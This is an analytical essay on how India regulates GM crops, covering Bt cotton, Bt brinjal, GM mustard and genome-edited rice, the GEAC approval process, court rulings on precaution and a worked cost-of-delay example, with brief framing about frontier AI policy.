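# Precaution and innovation in a developing country: India's regulation of GM crops and its implications for frontier AI

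## What India regulated, and who decides

A genetically modified (GM) crop is a plant into which scientists have inserted a gene, usually from another species. India began testing such crops in the 1990s, but the only one its farmers may legally grow is a cotton that makes its own insecticide, which the government approved in 2002. The regulator cleared an insect-resistant brinjal (aubergine) in 2009, but the environment minister stopped it a few months later. A GM mustard was approved in 2022 and immediately challenged in the Supreme Court. The government has also loosened its rules for some genome-edited plants, which keep no foreign gene, and in 2025 it launched two edited varieties of rice.

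Agriculture employs 44% of India's workforce. *Benefits, concerns, and sustainable alternatives to genetically modified crops* (Kole, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) cites this figure as a reason for other developing countries to study the Indian case. A better seed can raise the incomes of many poor people there, but a bad decision can hurt the same people. Governments outside the United States and the European Union now face a roughly similar choice about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

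### Bt, herbicide-tolerant and genome-edited crops

Bt stands for *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a soil bacterium that makes proteins poisonous to certain insects. To make a Bt crop, a laboratory copies one of the bacterium's genes into plant cells, either by shooting in particles coated with DNA or by using *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that naturally transfers DNA into plants. *An Outlook on Global Regulatory Landscape for Genome-Edited Crops* (Ahmad, Munawar and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of plant as the standard GM product. The plant makes the protein in its own tissues, so caterpillars that feed on it die and the farmer can spray less. Pests that the protein doesn't affect still need other treatment.

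A herbicide-tolerant (HT) crop survives a weedkiller that kills the plants around it. The best-known version carries a bacterial gene for an enzyme that keeps working in the presence of glyphosate, the weedkiller sold as Roundup. Weeds have only the ordinary enzyme, which glyphosate blocks, so the farmer can spray the whole field after the crop has come up. Bt crops replace some insecticide, but HT crops are grown with a weedkiller, and much of the dispute over them is about that weedkiller.

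India's GM mustard, Dhara Mustard Hybrid-11 (DMH-11), is harder to classify. Mustard flowers largely fertilise themselves, which makes it difficult to cross two lines to get hybrid seed. Scientists at the University of Delhi got round this with a gene called barnase, which stops one parent line from making pollen, and another called barstar, which restores fertility in the offspring. They also added a gene called bar, which makes the plant tolerate the weedkiller glufosinate, so seed producers can use it to kill unwanted plants. In *Gene Campaign & Anr. v. Union of India & Ors* (2024), the Supreme Court's ruling on the mustard, Justice B.V. Nagarathna held that nobody in government had ever determined whether this makes DMH-11 an HT crop.

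Genome editing changes the DNA a plant already has. In the most common method, CRISPR-Cas9, a piece of RNA about 20 letters long guides an enzyme, Cas9, to the matching place in the genome, where it cuts both strands. The cell usually repairs the break by rejoining the ends, and small errors in the repair can switch a gene off. If scientists also supply a template, the cell can copy a small change from it. Regulators call editing without a template SDN-1 and editing with one SDN-2, after "site-directed nuclease", the general name for the cutting enzyme. For Pusa DST Rice 1, one of India's two edited rices, the team switched off a gene that was suppressing the plant's resistance to stress, according to *rice nice*, an article in IIT Madras's magazine, Shaastra.

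Small changes of this sort also occur in nature as ordinary mutations, as the geneticist Fyodor Urnov pointed out at a 2018 conference (Friedrichs, Takasu and colleagues, 2019, *Meeting report of the OECD conference on “Genome Editing”*). This is the main argument for regulating edited plants more lightly, but it is about the finished plant. Most edited plants first receive the Cas9 gene by the same methods as a GM plant, and breeders later cross it out. Ahmad and colleagues note this and add that Cas9 can cause unintended deletions and rearrangements elsewhere in the genome.

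### What the government wanted and what critics feared

The case for Bt cotton began with one pest, the bollworm. *Analysing the Existing Regulatory Mechanism for GM Crops in India* (Banerji, 2026) describes the hope that the crop would reduce dependence on pesticides and benefit farmers, the farm economy and the environment. Bt brinjal similarly targeted the fruit and shoot borer. GM mustard was meant to raise yields and so cut the cost of importing cooking oil, much of which India buys abroad. According to a January 2023 report in Business Standard, the government also told the Supreme Court that Indians already ate imported oil from GM crops and that unfounded fears were hurting farmers, consumers and industry.

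Indian officials wanted to build a biotechnology industry as well as increase harvests, and India set up a Department of Biotechnology (DBT) in 1986. In *Genetically Modified Democracy*, Aniket Aga argues that public money and a liberalised domestic seed trade shaped India's GM crops, whereas companies and universities led in the United States, according to Richa Kumar's review of the book, *Regulating GM Crops in India* (The India Forum, 2023). Indian seed firms later challenged the royalties charged by Monsanto, the American company behind the first Bt cotton, and won better terms. Official enthusiasm for GM crops has not been uniform. In July 2026 the agriculture minister, Shivraj Singh Chouhan, who had launched the edited rice a year earlier, advocated non-GM research as the way to raise output of pulses and oilseeds, as Choubey (2026) reported in *Minister Shivraj Singh Chauhan bats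 for non-GM research*.

Critics worried about health because a GM food crop puts a new protein into the diet, and few studies follow its effects over a lifetime or across generations. They also worried about gene flow, in which pollen carries the inserted gene into neighbouring fields or wild relatives. This concern is greater in a centre of origin or diversity, a region where a crop first arose or where its varieties are most numerous, because varieties lost there may exist nowhere else. Activists made this argument about brinjal, and Justice Nagarathna accepted it for mustard. Critics also objected to the cost of seed. Farmers who plant hybrids must buy seed every year because the next generation loses the extra vigour, and breeders in India put the Bt trait only into hybrids. Opponents of HT crops added that weedkillers would harm small farms and rural livelihoods.

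Yet activists mostly took more mundane questions to the regulator and the courts. In Aga's account, they asked whether officials had followed their own procedures, done their checks and published the data. They were arguing within the state's own system of risk assessment, which is a good reason to look at how it works.

### How an application moves

In 1989 the Ministry of Environment & Forests issued *The Manufacture, Use, Import, Export and Storage of Hazardous Micro-Organisms* (the 1989 Rules). Their legal basis is the Environment (Protection) Act, 1986, a general statute on pollution and hazardous substances, and they took effect on 1 October 1993. Nobody may import, make, use or sell a genetically engineered organism without approval from a central committee. Release into the open is forbidden unless the committee allows it "in special cases". The Rules do not say what makes a case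 special, as Banerji complains. The legal definition of genetic engineering also covers removing a plant's own genetic material, so edited crops needed an exemption.

An applicant must first go through its own institution's biosafety committee. Every institution that handles genetically modified organisms must set one up, consisting of the head of the institution, its DNA scientists, a medical expert and one nominee of the Department of Biotechnology (DBT). The committee helps to write the site's emergency plan and oversees some minor experiments.

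The Review Committee on Genetic Manipulation (RCGM), which is part of DBT, is above it. Its members come from DBT and the national councils for medical, agricultural and industrial research, and include individual outside experts. RCGM monitors research projects, writes the safety manuals and reviews controlled field experiments to check that precautions are maintained. It may also set procedures that restrict or prohibit the production, sale, import or use of the organisms listed in the Rules.

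Then the plant goes outdoors for confined trials, on plots that the developer must keep apart from other fields. These trials need the central committee's consent, and in 2006 the Supreme Court ordered that none go ahead without it. A year later the court also required a distance of at least 200 metres from neighbouring fields of the same crop and a named scientist responsible for each trial. The mustard got approval for first-level trials at three sites in Rajasthan in September 2010, and for second-level trials nearly four years later, in July 2014, on condition that the state governments did not object. The developer runs or commissions the tests and compiles the results in a biosafety dossier, on which the regulator relies.

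The central committee is the Genetic Engineering Appraisal Committee (GEAC), a body of the environment ministry. A senior ministry official chairs it, with a representative of DBT as co-chair. Its original members included the heads of the research councils, the chairman of the pollution control board and three outside experts. A 2010 amendment, which FAOLEX's *Manufacture, Use, Import, Export and Storage of Hazardous Micro-organisms* (2010) summarises, replaced the clause on expert members. GEAC can demand further tests, attach conditions to an approval, inspect premises and accounts, and set fees. Its approvals last at most four years and can be renewed for two years at a time. It can revoke an approval if new evidence of harm appears, if the organism causes unforeseen damage, or if the developer breaks a condition. Banerji observes that the Rules contain no penalty for a committee that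 fails to use these powers. Anyone who appeals against GEAC must go to an authority that the same ministry appoints. Opponents of Bt cotton appealed in 2002, and the authority dismissed their case in 2003.

In practice, GEAC appears to advise rather than decide. The minister overrode it on brinjal in 2010, and in 2022 it "recommended" GM mustard on 18 October and the government accepted on 25 October. The A in its name stood for "Approval" until July 2010, when it changed to "Appraisal". Banerji reads the change as a wider mandate that includes risk assessment, though the new word fits an advisory committee at least as well.

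Nagarathna found no basis in the Rules for that last step. Rule 13, which governs approvals, gives the ministry no role, and she called its part in the mustard decision a "lateral intervention" that undermined the process. She also faulted the ministry for accepting GEAC's proposal without further thought or consultation with other departments. These complaints are in tension, because the first implies that the ministry should not have been deciding on the proposal at all. Her colleague on the bench, Justice Sanjay Karol, upheld the approval as independent, reasoned and in line with the Rules. If Nagarathna is right, a minister who wants to stop a crop, as happened with brinjal, has to rely on the general power in the 1986 Act to issue directions. The ministry's role remains unsettled, and it affects who should answer when a decision goes wrong.

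The 1989 Rules require GEAC's approval for food that contains engineered organisms. The Food Safety and Standards Act, 2006 separately restricts the making, distribution and import of GM food and puts the Food Safety and Standards Authority of India in charge. DBT's official list, *Rules, Acts & Guidelines*, includes an exemption from the 1989 Rules for processed food derived from modified organisms, so in principle GEAC regulates living seed and the food authority regulates processed food.

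States have a role because the Constitution gives them authority over agriculture. Under the 1989 Rules, a state committee headed by the chief secretary, the state's top civil servant, can inspect and punish, and a district committee can take samples and, in an emergency, intervene without notice. But the Rules call for these committees only "wherever necessary". States have had more effect by refusing consent to field trials, and Banerji counts only four governments that have given consent. Nagarathna thought the central government should have consulted the mustard-growing states before it approved the crop.

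DBT exists to promote biotechnology and funds much of the research, but it is also involved in nearly every stage of regulation. It nominates a member to each institutional committee, houses RCGM and supplies GEAC's co-chair. The department supervising a crop's early trials therefore has the relevant expertise, and also the most to gain if the crop succeeds.

### Public interest litigation

Opponents of a GM crop who fail to persuade GEAC or the ministry can file a public interest litigation (PIL), in which a citizen or group brings a case in one of India's higher courts on behalf of the public. Unlike in an ordinary suit, the petitioner need not have suffered the wrong personally. Indian judges opened this route around 1980 and used it heavily for environmental disputes. A petitioner can go directly to the Supreme Court under Article 32 of the Constitution by alleging breach of a fundamental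 right, and the court has interpreted the right to life to include a safe and healthy environment. Petitioners usually ask for a writ of mandamus, which orders an authority to do its legal duty.

The environmentalist Vandana Shiva filed the first petition on GM crops in 1999. In 2004 the group Gene Campaign asked the Supreme Court to have the 1989 Rules rewritten or struck down, and to suspend trials and approvals until a sound system was in place, especially for crops that originated in India. In 2005 the activist Aruna Rodrigues and others petitioned for a ban on any release without independent safety tests and published results. The court has kept these cases open for two decades and issued interim orders. In September 2006 it told GEAC to withhold all approvals, then lifted the order for Bt cotton the next May. In November 2022 it told the government not to allow planting of the mustard,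 as Mishra, Kumar and Mukherjee reported in *SC orders status quo on sowing of GM mustard*. Such an order can make a crop miss its sowing season before the court has ruled on whether it is safe.

Aga argues that opposition to Bt brinjal was broad because everyone eats, so anyone could claim a stake in the crop in a way they could not with a dam or a logging permit. Kumar replies in The India Forum that public interest litigation and the coalition politics of the 1990s and 2000s may explain as much as the nature of the crop. She seems right that people can do little with a stake unless they have somewhere to press their claim.

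### The four cases

| Crop | What happened | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bt cotton | GEAC approved it on 5 April 2002 | On sale; the only GM crop that Indian farmers grow commercially |
| Bt brinjal | GEAC cleared it in October 2009; the environment minister imposed a moratorium in February 2010 | Moratorium, with no end date |
| GM mustard (DMH-11) | GEAC and the ministry approved environmental release, a step before commercial sale, in October 2022; the Supreme Court stopped planting in November 2022 and split on the approval on 23 July 2024 | Not on sale; no final ruling known |
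| Genome-edited rice | The government exempted SDN-1 and SDN-2 plants from GEAC approval in 2022 and launched two varieties on 4 May 2025 | First commercial growing of one variety planned for this winter |

After the judges split, the mustard case went to a three-judge bench. In March 2025 the bench gave the government more time and moved the hearing to 15 April, according to LawChakra's *Supreme Court Delays Hearing on GM Mustard Case Until April 15*. The rice has moved faster. At its launch, Rediff's *India Rolls Out Next-Gen Rice Varieties* (2025) reported that it was at least four to five years from farmers' fields because breeders still had to multiply the seed. By August 2026, Vajiram & Ravi's *Gene-Edited Rice Varieties* listed Pusa DST Rice 1 as due for commercial production in the coming winter season, though this is thin evidence because the page comes from an exam-coaching firm.

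## Deciding how much precaution to take

The 1989 Rules gave GEAC the power to approve or refuse a GM crop, but no standard for how much doubt should lead it to refuse. Ministries with different aims filled part of that gap as they went along, and the Supreme Court filled more of it in two judgments about polluting factories.

### Four stances toward GM crops

In *The Politics of Precaution*, Paarlberg (2001) compared policies on GM crops in Kenya, Brazil, India and China by whether they sped up or slowed the crops' spread. He sorted policies into four types. Promotional policies speed up the spread, permissive policies are neutral, precautionary policies slow it for some public reason without banning the crops, and preventive policies block them.

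For biosafety, the protection of other plants, animals and the wider environment, he defined the stances by what a regulator looks for. A promotional regulator does little or no screening, or accepts another country's approval. A permissive one examines each crop for risks that tests can demonstrate and holds GM crops to the same standard as ordinary ones, which can be high. Paarlberg's example is the United States. A precautionary regulator also holds crops back over undemonstrated risks because the technique is new. A preventive one assumes every GM crop is dangerous and refuses them all.

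Paarlberg scored four other policy areas as well. In 1999 and 2000 India occupied all four positions at once.

| Policy area | India's stance | Reason for the score |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual property | Preventive | No law gave breeders rights over new plant varieties |
| Biosafety | Precautionary | Regulators held crops back over hypothetical risks as well as demonstrated ones |
| Trade | Preventive | The government in effect barred imports of GM commodities, and exporters sold soybean meal as GM-free |
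| Food safety and consumer choice | Permissive | GM plants needed a separate check for toxins and allergens, but not a stricter one |
| Public research | Promotional | DBT spent about $6 million between 1989 and 1997, mostly on developing GM plants |

The two preventive scores have little to do with fear of the technology. India had avoided world food markets in general since its dependence on food aid in the 1960s. A dispute over farmers' rights to seed stalled a plant variety law in Parliament until it passed in 2001. Foreign companies came anyway, bringing hybrids, which need no such law to protect them. Biosafety review kept GM crops out of the fields. By mid-2001 India had approved no GM crops, while farmers in most of Europe could still legally plant a few, even though the European Union had stopped new approvals in 1998.

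Paarlberg's scale measures how far a policy holds the crops back, not whether holding them back was wise. Even his classification of India's biosafety policy as precautionary is debatable. DBT's written guidelines called for evidence about demonstrable risks, much as the American rules did. A 1998 revision also required developers to show that the crop would pay, which let regulators weigh benefits against risks. Regulators were more cautious in practice. In 1999, for example, they asked the developer of an earlier GM mustard for another year of trials to check its effect on soil nutrients, a question they had not raised before. Paarlberg counts this as precaution, but the regulators could fairly have said that they were filling a gap in the data.

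### The precautionary principle in Indian law

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in how serious the feared damage must be, whether the cost of preventing it counts, and who has to prove what. In the weak version, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a government from acting on a serious danger. The standard text, Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, covers threats of "serious or irreversible damage" and bars governments from using a lack of "full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". A regulator can follow it and still approve a risky crop with safeguards. In strong versions, the uncertainty itself counts against the product, and the developer must show that it is safe before anyone may use it.

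India's Supreme Court adopted a strong version of the precautionary principle in 1996, in *Vellore Citizens' Welfare Forum v. Union of India*, a case about tanneries polluting land and water in Tamil Nadu. Justice Kuldip Singh, writing for a three-judge bench, declared the principle part of Indian environmental law. His wording left out "full" and "cost-effective", which appear in the Rio Declaration's version, so the state could act on weaker evidence and with less regard to cost. He also put the burden on the developer to show that a project was "environmentally benign". He found the principle already implied in the Constitution and in several statutes, including the Environment (Protection) Act, 1986. GEAC works under that Act, so the ruling also applied to GM crops.

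Three years later, in *A.P. Pollution Control Board v. Prof. M.V. Nayudu (Retd.)* (1999), two judges set out to explain what Singh had meant. The case concerned a company that wanted to make castor-oil products near two reservoirs that supply Hyderabad and Secunderabad. The state government had banned such industry within ten kilometres of the lakes but then exempted the company. The pollution board still refused consent. A retired judge, hearing the appeal without a technical colleague, overruled the board, relying on scientists' affidavits, one of them from the company's chairman. The High Court declined to interfere because the matter was technical.

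Justices S.B. Majmudar and M. Jagannadha Rao reasoned that precaution is needed because science has limits. Researchers test toxins on animals because they cannot test them on people, they often have to guess at past exposure, and a cancer may appear years after its cause. The judges therefore doubted the older approach, which they found in the Stockholm Declaration of 1972, because it assumed that scientists could tell officials in time how much damage the environment would absorb. They concluded that officials should err on the side of caution.

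The judges were more precise than Singh about the burden of proof. They required anyone who wants to change the status quo to show the absence of a "reasonable ecological or medical concern", as a reasonable person would judge it. If there is too little evidence to show this, the presumption favours the environment. This standard is much lower than proof of safety. The judges were inconsistent, though. They wrote that it "may be appropriate" to shift the burden where there is an identifiable risk of serious harm, but shortly afterwards they shifted it outright. They also accepted that the principle was still "evolving" and that its effects depend on the circumstances of each case.

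They shifted the burden because, they reasoned, it would be unfair to place it on people trying to preserve a less polluted state of affairs. This reasoning suits the reservoir near Hyderabad, where the status quo was drinking water with no factory beside it, better than it suits GM cotton. In parts of India's cotton belt, farmers were spraying insecticide up to 14 times a season, and the new crop needed fewer sprayings. A court that protected the status quo in both cases would preserve clean water near Hyderabad but heavy spraying in the cotton belt. Neither judgment deals with this problem, and in 2024 the two judges in the mustard case still disagreed about how much precaution the law requires.

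### The case for caution

The argument for holding back a GM crop starts from irreversibility. Once a gene has spread into wild plants or saved seed, it keeps copying itself even if GEAC revokes the crop's approval. Introduced species show how much damage an irreversible spread can do. According to Paarlberg, a cordgrass that China brought in from Europe in 1963 and 1964 drove more than 200 native species to extinction in southern coastal areas. But he also points out that crops seldom become invasive, because plants bred for human use compete badly outside a tended field, which weakens the comparison. The remaining worry is that genes could spread to the crops' wild and weedy relatives, which don't need tending.

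The next premise is that India has more to lose than most countries because it is a centre of diversity for some crops. Paarlberg accepts that valuable genetic resources could justify a precautionary policy, but the premise has to be judged crop by crop, and it does not apply to a crop with no local relatives. Kenya was slow to admit a GM sweet potato and Brazil a GM soybean, although, as he points out, neither crop has wild relatives in the region to which its genes could spread. In India the premise is a serious reason for caution with brinjal, and with mustard if Justice Nagarathna was right about its origins.

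Caution also looks wiser where the state cannot enforce the conditions it attaches to an approval. Farmers were growing unapproved Bt cotton before the official release in 2002. Kolady and Herring, in *Regulation of Genetically Engineered Crops in India*, say this raised serious questions about the state's capacity to regulate. Roy (2013), in *Toward Genetic Democracy?*, describes a regulatory nightmare that the state had still not ended a decade later. The developer of the earlier GM mustard expected that farmers might have to keep it 40 to 50 metres from other fields, a condition that would do little if nobody checked the distance.

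But a state that cannot enforce conditions on a crop cannot enforce a ban on it either. Brazilian soybean growers smuggled GM seed in from Argentina while a court was delaying approval at home, much as Indian farmers got GM cotton before it was approved. A government in that position may be choosing between a crop that it has tested and partly controls and a similar one that it hasn't tested at all. Weak enforcement seems a better reason to hire inspectors than to refuse crops.

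The last premise is that losses fall hardest on small farmers. A large farm can survive a bad season with a new seed, but a smallholder who borrowed to buy the seed may not. The cotton crisis of 1998 showed how this happens, although the input that failed then was conventional insecticide, not GM seed. Small farmers had borrowed at high interest to buy insecticides that no longer killed the bollworm, bad weather made things worse, and as many as 500 of them killed themselves. The higher price of GM seed adds to what a farmer stands to lose.

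Many critics worry as much about corporate power as about biology. According to figures from the activist Hope Shand, which Roy cites, the ten largest seed companies' share of the world's commercial seed sales rose from 37% in 1995 to 73% in 2009. Supporters of the industry reply that a single engineered trait costs over $130 million to develop, more than public institutes can usually afford. If so, strict regulation favors the companies that the critics distrust, because those companies are best able to pay for each extra year of trials.

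### The case against caution

Opponents of caution first point to the people who would have gained from the crop. Michael Lipton, a development economist whom Paarlberg quotes, thought that the probable gains from GM food staples in poor countries far outweighed the mostly remote environmental risks, even without controls. He asked whether lower safety standards were justified there if the crops would save many more lives than they took.

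His argument was about locally grown staples, and India's first GM crop was cotton, but cotton growers still had something to gain. DBT reported that in the 1998 trials Bt cotton yielded 40% more than ordinary cotton with five fewer sprayings. Paarlberg estimated that a farmer with five hectares would save about 2,000 rupees ($50) a crop on chemicals. Farmers could reasonably expect less, because the trials were controlled and the department reporting them had an interest in the crop.

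Hunger had been a more pressing argument for new crops a generation earlier. In 1965 and 1966 the agriculture minister, C. Subramaniam, imported high-yielding Mexican wheat over objections that nobody had tested it widely in India and that it would favour big farmers. He could answer that the alternative was continued dependence on American food aid. By 2000 the government held a surplus of 27 million tonnes of wheat, so nobody could make that argument for GM crops, although several hundred million villagers were still poor and badly fed.

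Another argument is that officials had tolerated the risks of conventional farming for decades, seldom interfering when farmers cleared natural habitat, ruined irrigated land with salt or killed harmless species with insecticide. A GM crop should therefore be judged by whether it is worse than what it replaces. This argument is strong for Bt cotton. It is less clear-cut for HT crops because their growers use more glyphosate, although Paarlberg reports that American soybean farmers cut their use of more toxic and longer-lasting weedkillers by a larger amount.

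The broadest objection is that no trial can prove a crop is harmless, so a regulator who insists on certainty can always ask for another one. Supporters of GM crops point to experience instead. By 1998 Bt cotton covered 40% of American cotton land, and farmers in Australia, South Africa and China were growing it too, without incident by Paarlberg's account. That is good evidence about Bt cotton, but it can't settle how Bt brinjal would affect brinjal's wild relatives in India, because none of those countries was growing Bt brinjal among them.

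Official assurances of safety have also been badly wrong before. For a decade British officials told the public that beef from cattle with mad cow disease was safe to eat. In 1996 it became clear that eating it could be fatal, and by 2000 77 people had died. Europeans became much less willing to accept that GM food was safe just because regulators had found nothing wrong with it.

The objection is weaker than it looks when applied to Indian law as the judges explained it in 1999. They asked the developer to dispel reasonable concerns, which a developer can do, rather than to provide certainty. People can still disagree about which concerns are reasonable, and for a GM crop the ministries and their committees decide that first.

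### A promotional state and a cautious ministry

Paarlberg was puzzled that India's government both paid to develop GM crops and held them back. Ronald Herring, a political scientist at Cornell University, attributes this conflict to where India placed its regulator. He regards India's farm biotechnology policy as that of a developmental state, which tries to direct economic growth and accepts uncertainty as part of any change. But the environment ministry, whose job is to prevent damage, handled the final stage of approval.

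Herring thinks much of genetic engineering involves Knightian uncertainty, where nobody can put a probability on the outcome. If officials treat that uncertainty as a risk in itself, no conceivable evidence can satisfy them. He thinks this is why India put a moratorium on Bt brinjal despite the success of Bt cotton.

China's experience seems to support Paarlberg's recommendation that other countries give their agriculture ministries a larger part in approvals. China put its biosafety committee in the agriculture ministry, screened only for demonstrated risks, and approved Bt cotton in 1997. But it also had no independent courts, press or campaigning groups to challenge a decision, so its example cannot show how much the choice of ministry mattered.

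India's record only partly fits Herring's thesis, which explains why a minister could intervene, and why he might want to, better than it explains what the expert committees did. GEAC, the environment ministry's committee, cleared both Bt cotton and Bt brinjal, and only the minister blocked the brinjal. DBT's committee, RCGM, became more cautious after campaigners attacked the cotton trials it had allowed in 1998. Paarlberg gives more weight to such outside pressure. He adds that the crops became controversial first in rich countries, and that Indian campaigners took up the criticisms from there.

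Kole and colleagues describe the Indian system as traditionally risk-averse, but they also blame its delays and paralysis on the division of work among several ministries. They propose a single National Biotechnology Coordination Council. If they are right, some of what looks like precaution in India is delay that makes nobody safer.

Herring's critics would say that he treats the dispute too much as one about evidence. In *Science in the Risk Politics of Bt Brinjal*, Shah argues that even rigorous, independent scientific risk assessment has inherent limits, and that the public should also debate what kind of society it wants. People were already having something like that debate, but in terms of biosafety. Vandana Shiva's foundation challenged the 1998 cotton trials over how they were approved. In Paarlberg's view, its main objection was to Monsanto, which had acquired rights to a "terminator"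 technology that would make saved seed sterile. Nobody had put that technology into any crop. More field trials could not have resolved Shiva's objection, because they cannot settle who should own seed.

### What a delay costs

When the disagreement really is about risk, the value of a delay depends on what people learn during it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a new crop would earn farmers 100 a year for the next 20 years, after which something better will replace it whether or not anyone has planted it. Releasing it has a 10% chance of causing irreversible harm of 10,000. Gains and losses count the same whenever they occur.

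If the government releases the crop now, farmers earn 20 × 100 = 2,000. The expected harm is 10% of 10,000, which is 1,000. Release is therefore worth 2,000 − 1,000 = 1,000 on average.

Now suppose that scientists can run a perfect test that takes *n* years, and that nobody plants the crop until they finish. There is a 90% chance that they clear it, and farmers then earn 100 a year for the 20 − *n* years that are left. Otherwise they find the danger and the government refuses the crop, which is worth nothing but does no damage. Leaving aside the price of the test, waiting is worth

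0.9 × 100 × (20 − *n*).

For a three-year test, this comes to 0.9 × 100 × 17 = 1,530, about 50% more than releasing immediately. The two choices are equal when 90 × (20 − *n*) = 1,000, or *n* = 8.9, so testing is better than immediate release if it takes less than about nine years.

A three-year delay without a study gives up the same three harvests, worth 300, and the chance of harm is still 10% afterwards because nobody has studied it. Releasing the crop then is worth 1,700 − 1,000 = 700, which is 300 less than releasing it at the start. After ten years of delay without a study, release is worth nothing, because the value of the remaining harvests only equals the expected harm. If a government keeps postponing the decision, the effect is eventually the same as refusing the crop.

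Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the three-year test catches 80% of dangerous crops and wrongly rejects 10% of harmless ones. Harmless crops that pass contribute 0.9 × 0.9 × 1,700 = 1,377. There is also a 2% chance that the crop is dangerous and passes anyway, which subtracts 0.02 × (10,000 − 1,700) = 166. Waiting is then worth 1,211, and it is better than releasing at once only if the test takes less than about five and a half years. If the test catches just half of the dangerous crops, waiting is worth 962, and the government would do slightly better to release at once.

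| Decision | Average value |
|---|---|
| Release now | 1,000 |
| Wait three years for a perfect test | 1,530 |
| Wait three years for a test that catches 80% of dangerous crops | 1,211 |
| Wait three years for a test that catches 50% | 962 |
| Wait three years without a study, then release | 700 |
| Never release | 0 |

*Both imperfect tests wrongly condemn 10% of harmless crops.*

The decision depends heavily on how large and permanent the harm would be. If withdrawing the crop could hold the damage to 1,000, testing it would be pointless, because even a dangerous crop would do more good than harm. The probability of harm matters as much. If it is 1% instead of 10%, releasing now is worth 1,900, and a perfect test is worth waiting for only if it takes less than ten months. Lipton and the campaigners could agree on all the arithmetic and still reach opposite answers, because he thought the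 danger remote and they did not. Herring's point about uncertainty applies here too, because nobody knows the true probability.

The averages also don't show who gains and who loses. The gain of 100 a year goes to the farmers who grow the crop, while much of the harm could fall on people who never planted it. A family that one failed harvest would ruin has reason to want a longer wait than these figures suggest, while a family already in debt for insecticide that no longer works has reason to want a shorter one.

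## Releasing the first crop and controlling it afterwards: Bt cotton

India spent most of a decade testing Bt cotton, and farmers in Gujarat were growing it before the tests ended. GEAC's approval in 2002 set conditions on where, how and for how long anyone could plant it. Officials still controlled formal approvals, but they largely lost control over what farmers planted and how.

### The trials and the unapproved seed

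In 1990 Monsanto asked to run field trials. *Farmer-suicide in India* (Thomas and De Tavernier, 2017) reports that DBT refused in 1993 because the company's fee was too high and officials doubted that its American cotton would cross well with Indian plants. In 1995 DBT let Mahyco, an Indian seed company, test local cotton bred with Monsanto's gene. Monsanto bought a share of Mahyco in 1998, and the two set up a joint venture, Mahyco-Monsanto Biotech.

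That summer the venture planted 40 one-acre plots in five states. According to Thomas and De Tavernier, DBT had not yet given permission. A farmers' movement in Karnataka burned trial fields in November, with the consent of some of the farmers who owned them. The Supreme Court halted trials until GEAC could vouch for their safety. DBT responded by changing the rules so that its own committee, RCGM, could allow trials of up to an acre each and 20 acres in total.

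GEAC was not satisfied with the results because the developer had allegedly run the trials when there were few pests. If so, the 40% yield gain DBT reported for 1998 is hard to explain, since the Bt gene can raise yields only by preventing insect damage. In June 2001 GEAC ordered another round of trials, with the Indian Council of Agricultural Research observing.

A few months later officials found that farmers in Gujarat were already growing Bt cotton. A local company, Navbharat Seeds, had bred Monsanto's gene into a hybrid called Navbharat 151 and sold it without a licence or approval. Bollworms were bad that year, and the hybrid survived while ordinary cotton nearby did not. GEAC banned the seed and ordered the standing crop destroyed, but the state government would not enforce the order against farmers with a good harvest in the field.

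Breeders and farmers kept multiplying the gene. Anyone who holds seed can copy it, much like an AI model that anyone can download, so a ban on one company did little to stop them. Thomas and De Tavernier cite an estimate that by 2007 illegal seed covered 1.2 million hectares and legal seed 6.2 million, which makes about one hectare in six of GM cotton illegal.

### The conditions of the 2002 approval

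GEAC approved three Mahyco hybrids on 26 March 2002, and the formal letter followed on 5 April. The approval came five months after the illegal crop was discovered in Gujarat, but nobody can show that the crop forced the decision.

The approval ran for three years. It excluded northern India, where officials feared that the hybrids would catch leaf curl, a viral disease. It also required a refuge of ordinary cotton around each Bt field, covering at least five rows or 20% of the sown area, whichever was more. The refuge slows the spread of resistance because insects that feed there are not exposed to the toxin. The company had to supply the ordinary seed in a separate packet.

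GEAC enforced the conditions it could apply from its own office. When the first approvals ran out in 2005, it refused to renew the Mahyco hybrids in Andhra Pradesh, where farmers had complained of poor crops. It also licensed new hybrids, one in 2004 and 16 more of Mahyco-Monsanto's in 2006. The refuge requirement was harder to enforce because millions of farmers had to comply every season, on plots that no inspector was likely to visit.

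### What farmers gained

Legal Bt cotton grew from 50,000 hectares in its first season to 9.3 million in 2011–12, or 88% of India's cotton land. Vandana Shiva argues that farmers had no real choice because Bt was the only seed on the market. Some dealers in Andhra Pradesh stopped stocking ordinary seed, but only after most of their customers had switched. The early growth is therefore better evidence of what farmers wanted than the later figures are.

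The best-known estimate of the gains from Bt cotton comes from Kathage and Qaim (2012), in *Economic impacts and impact dynamics of Bt (Bacillus thuringiensis) cotton in India*. They surveyed 533 farmers in four southern and central states four times between 2002 and 2008. Because they followed the same households, they could remove fixed differences between farmers, such as skill, that might explain both adoption and better results. They found that Bt raised yields per acre by 24%, profits by 50% and, in 2006–2008, household spending by 18%. ISAAA, which promotes biotechnology, reports in *Bt Cotton Adoption in India Impacts Yields, Profits, and Living Standards* (2020) that insecticide use fell by more than 40% in the same data. *Genetically Modified Crops and Food Security*, which also uses household surveys from 2002 to 2008, reports that families who adopted Bt ate about 5% more calories.

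Only 198 of the surveyed farmers took part in all four rounds, as the statistician Ian Plewis points out in *GM Cotton and Suicide Rates for Indian Farmers* (2014). Farmers may also have given the expensive seed their best plots and most of their attention. Comparing a household with itself does not remove this problem, which researchers call cultivation bias.

The sample also included nobody from the north. In *Adopting Hybrid Bt Cotton* (2019), Plewis used official statistics to compare trends before and after Bt arrived in Haryana, Punjab and Rajasthan. Insecticide fell as a share of farmers' costs in all three states, but yields rose clearly only in Rajasthan. He found no convincing rise in profits in any of the three. In Haryana and Rajasthan, higher seed costs offset what farmers saved on insecticide.

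### How the pink bollworm became resistant

The pink bollworm is a moth whose caterpillars eat cotton seeds inside the boll, where sprays hardly reach them. Its resistance to Cry1Ac, the toxin in the first Bt cotton, is usually recessive, so a caterpillar needs a resistant copy of the gene from both parents to survive. In China's Yangtze valley, about one copy in 200 was resistant between 2012 and 2015, according to *Molecular Genetic Basis of Lab- and Field-Selected Bt Resistance in Pink Bollworm* (Fabrick, Li and colleagues, 2023). At that rate, about one caterpillar in 40,000 would inherit two resistant copies.

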